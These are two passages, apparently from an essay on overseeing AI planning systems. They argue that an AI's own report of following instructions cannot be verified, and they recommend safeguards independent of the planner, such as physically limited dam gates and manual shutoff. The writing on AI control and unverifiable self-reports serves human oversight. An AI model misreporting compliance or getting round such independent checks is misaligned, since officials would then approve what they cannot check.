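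Moving the duty earlier works only if someone can tell whether the system follows the instructions. An instruction to protect tenants, for example, assumes that the system can recognise from messy records who the tenants are and what threatens them. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and colleagues in which language models did well on tidy written examples of moral problems but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts from noisy material. If the system's own report is the only evidence that it followed an instruction, the official is again approving something she can't check.

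Limits that don't depend on the planner are safer. Engineers could build the gates so that they physically cannot release more water than the channel holds, and an operator could close them by hand if a separate gauge showed the river rising too fast. The official can understand and test both measures even if nobody can explain the planner's reasoning. But these measures protect only against dangers someone anticipated, so the less people understand a plan, the smaller its first version should be.
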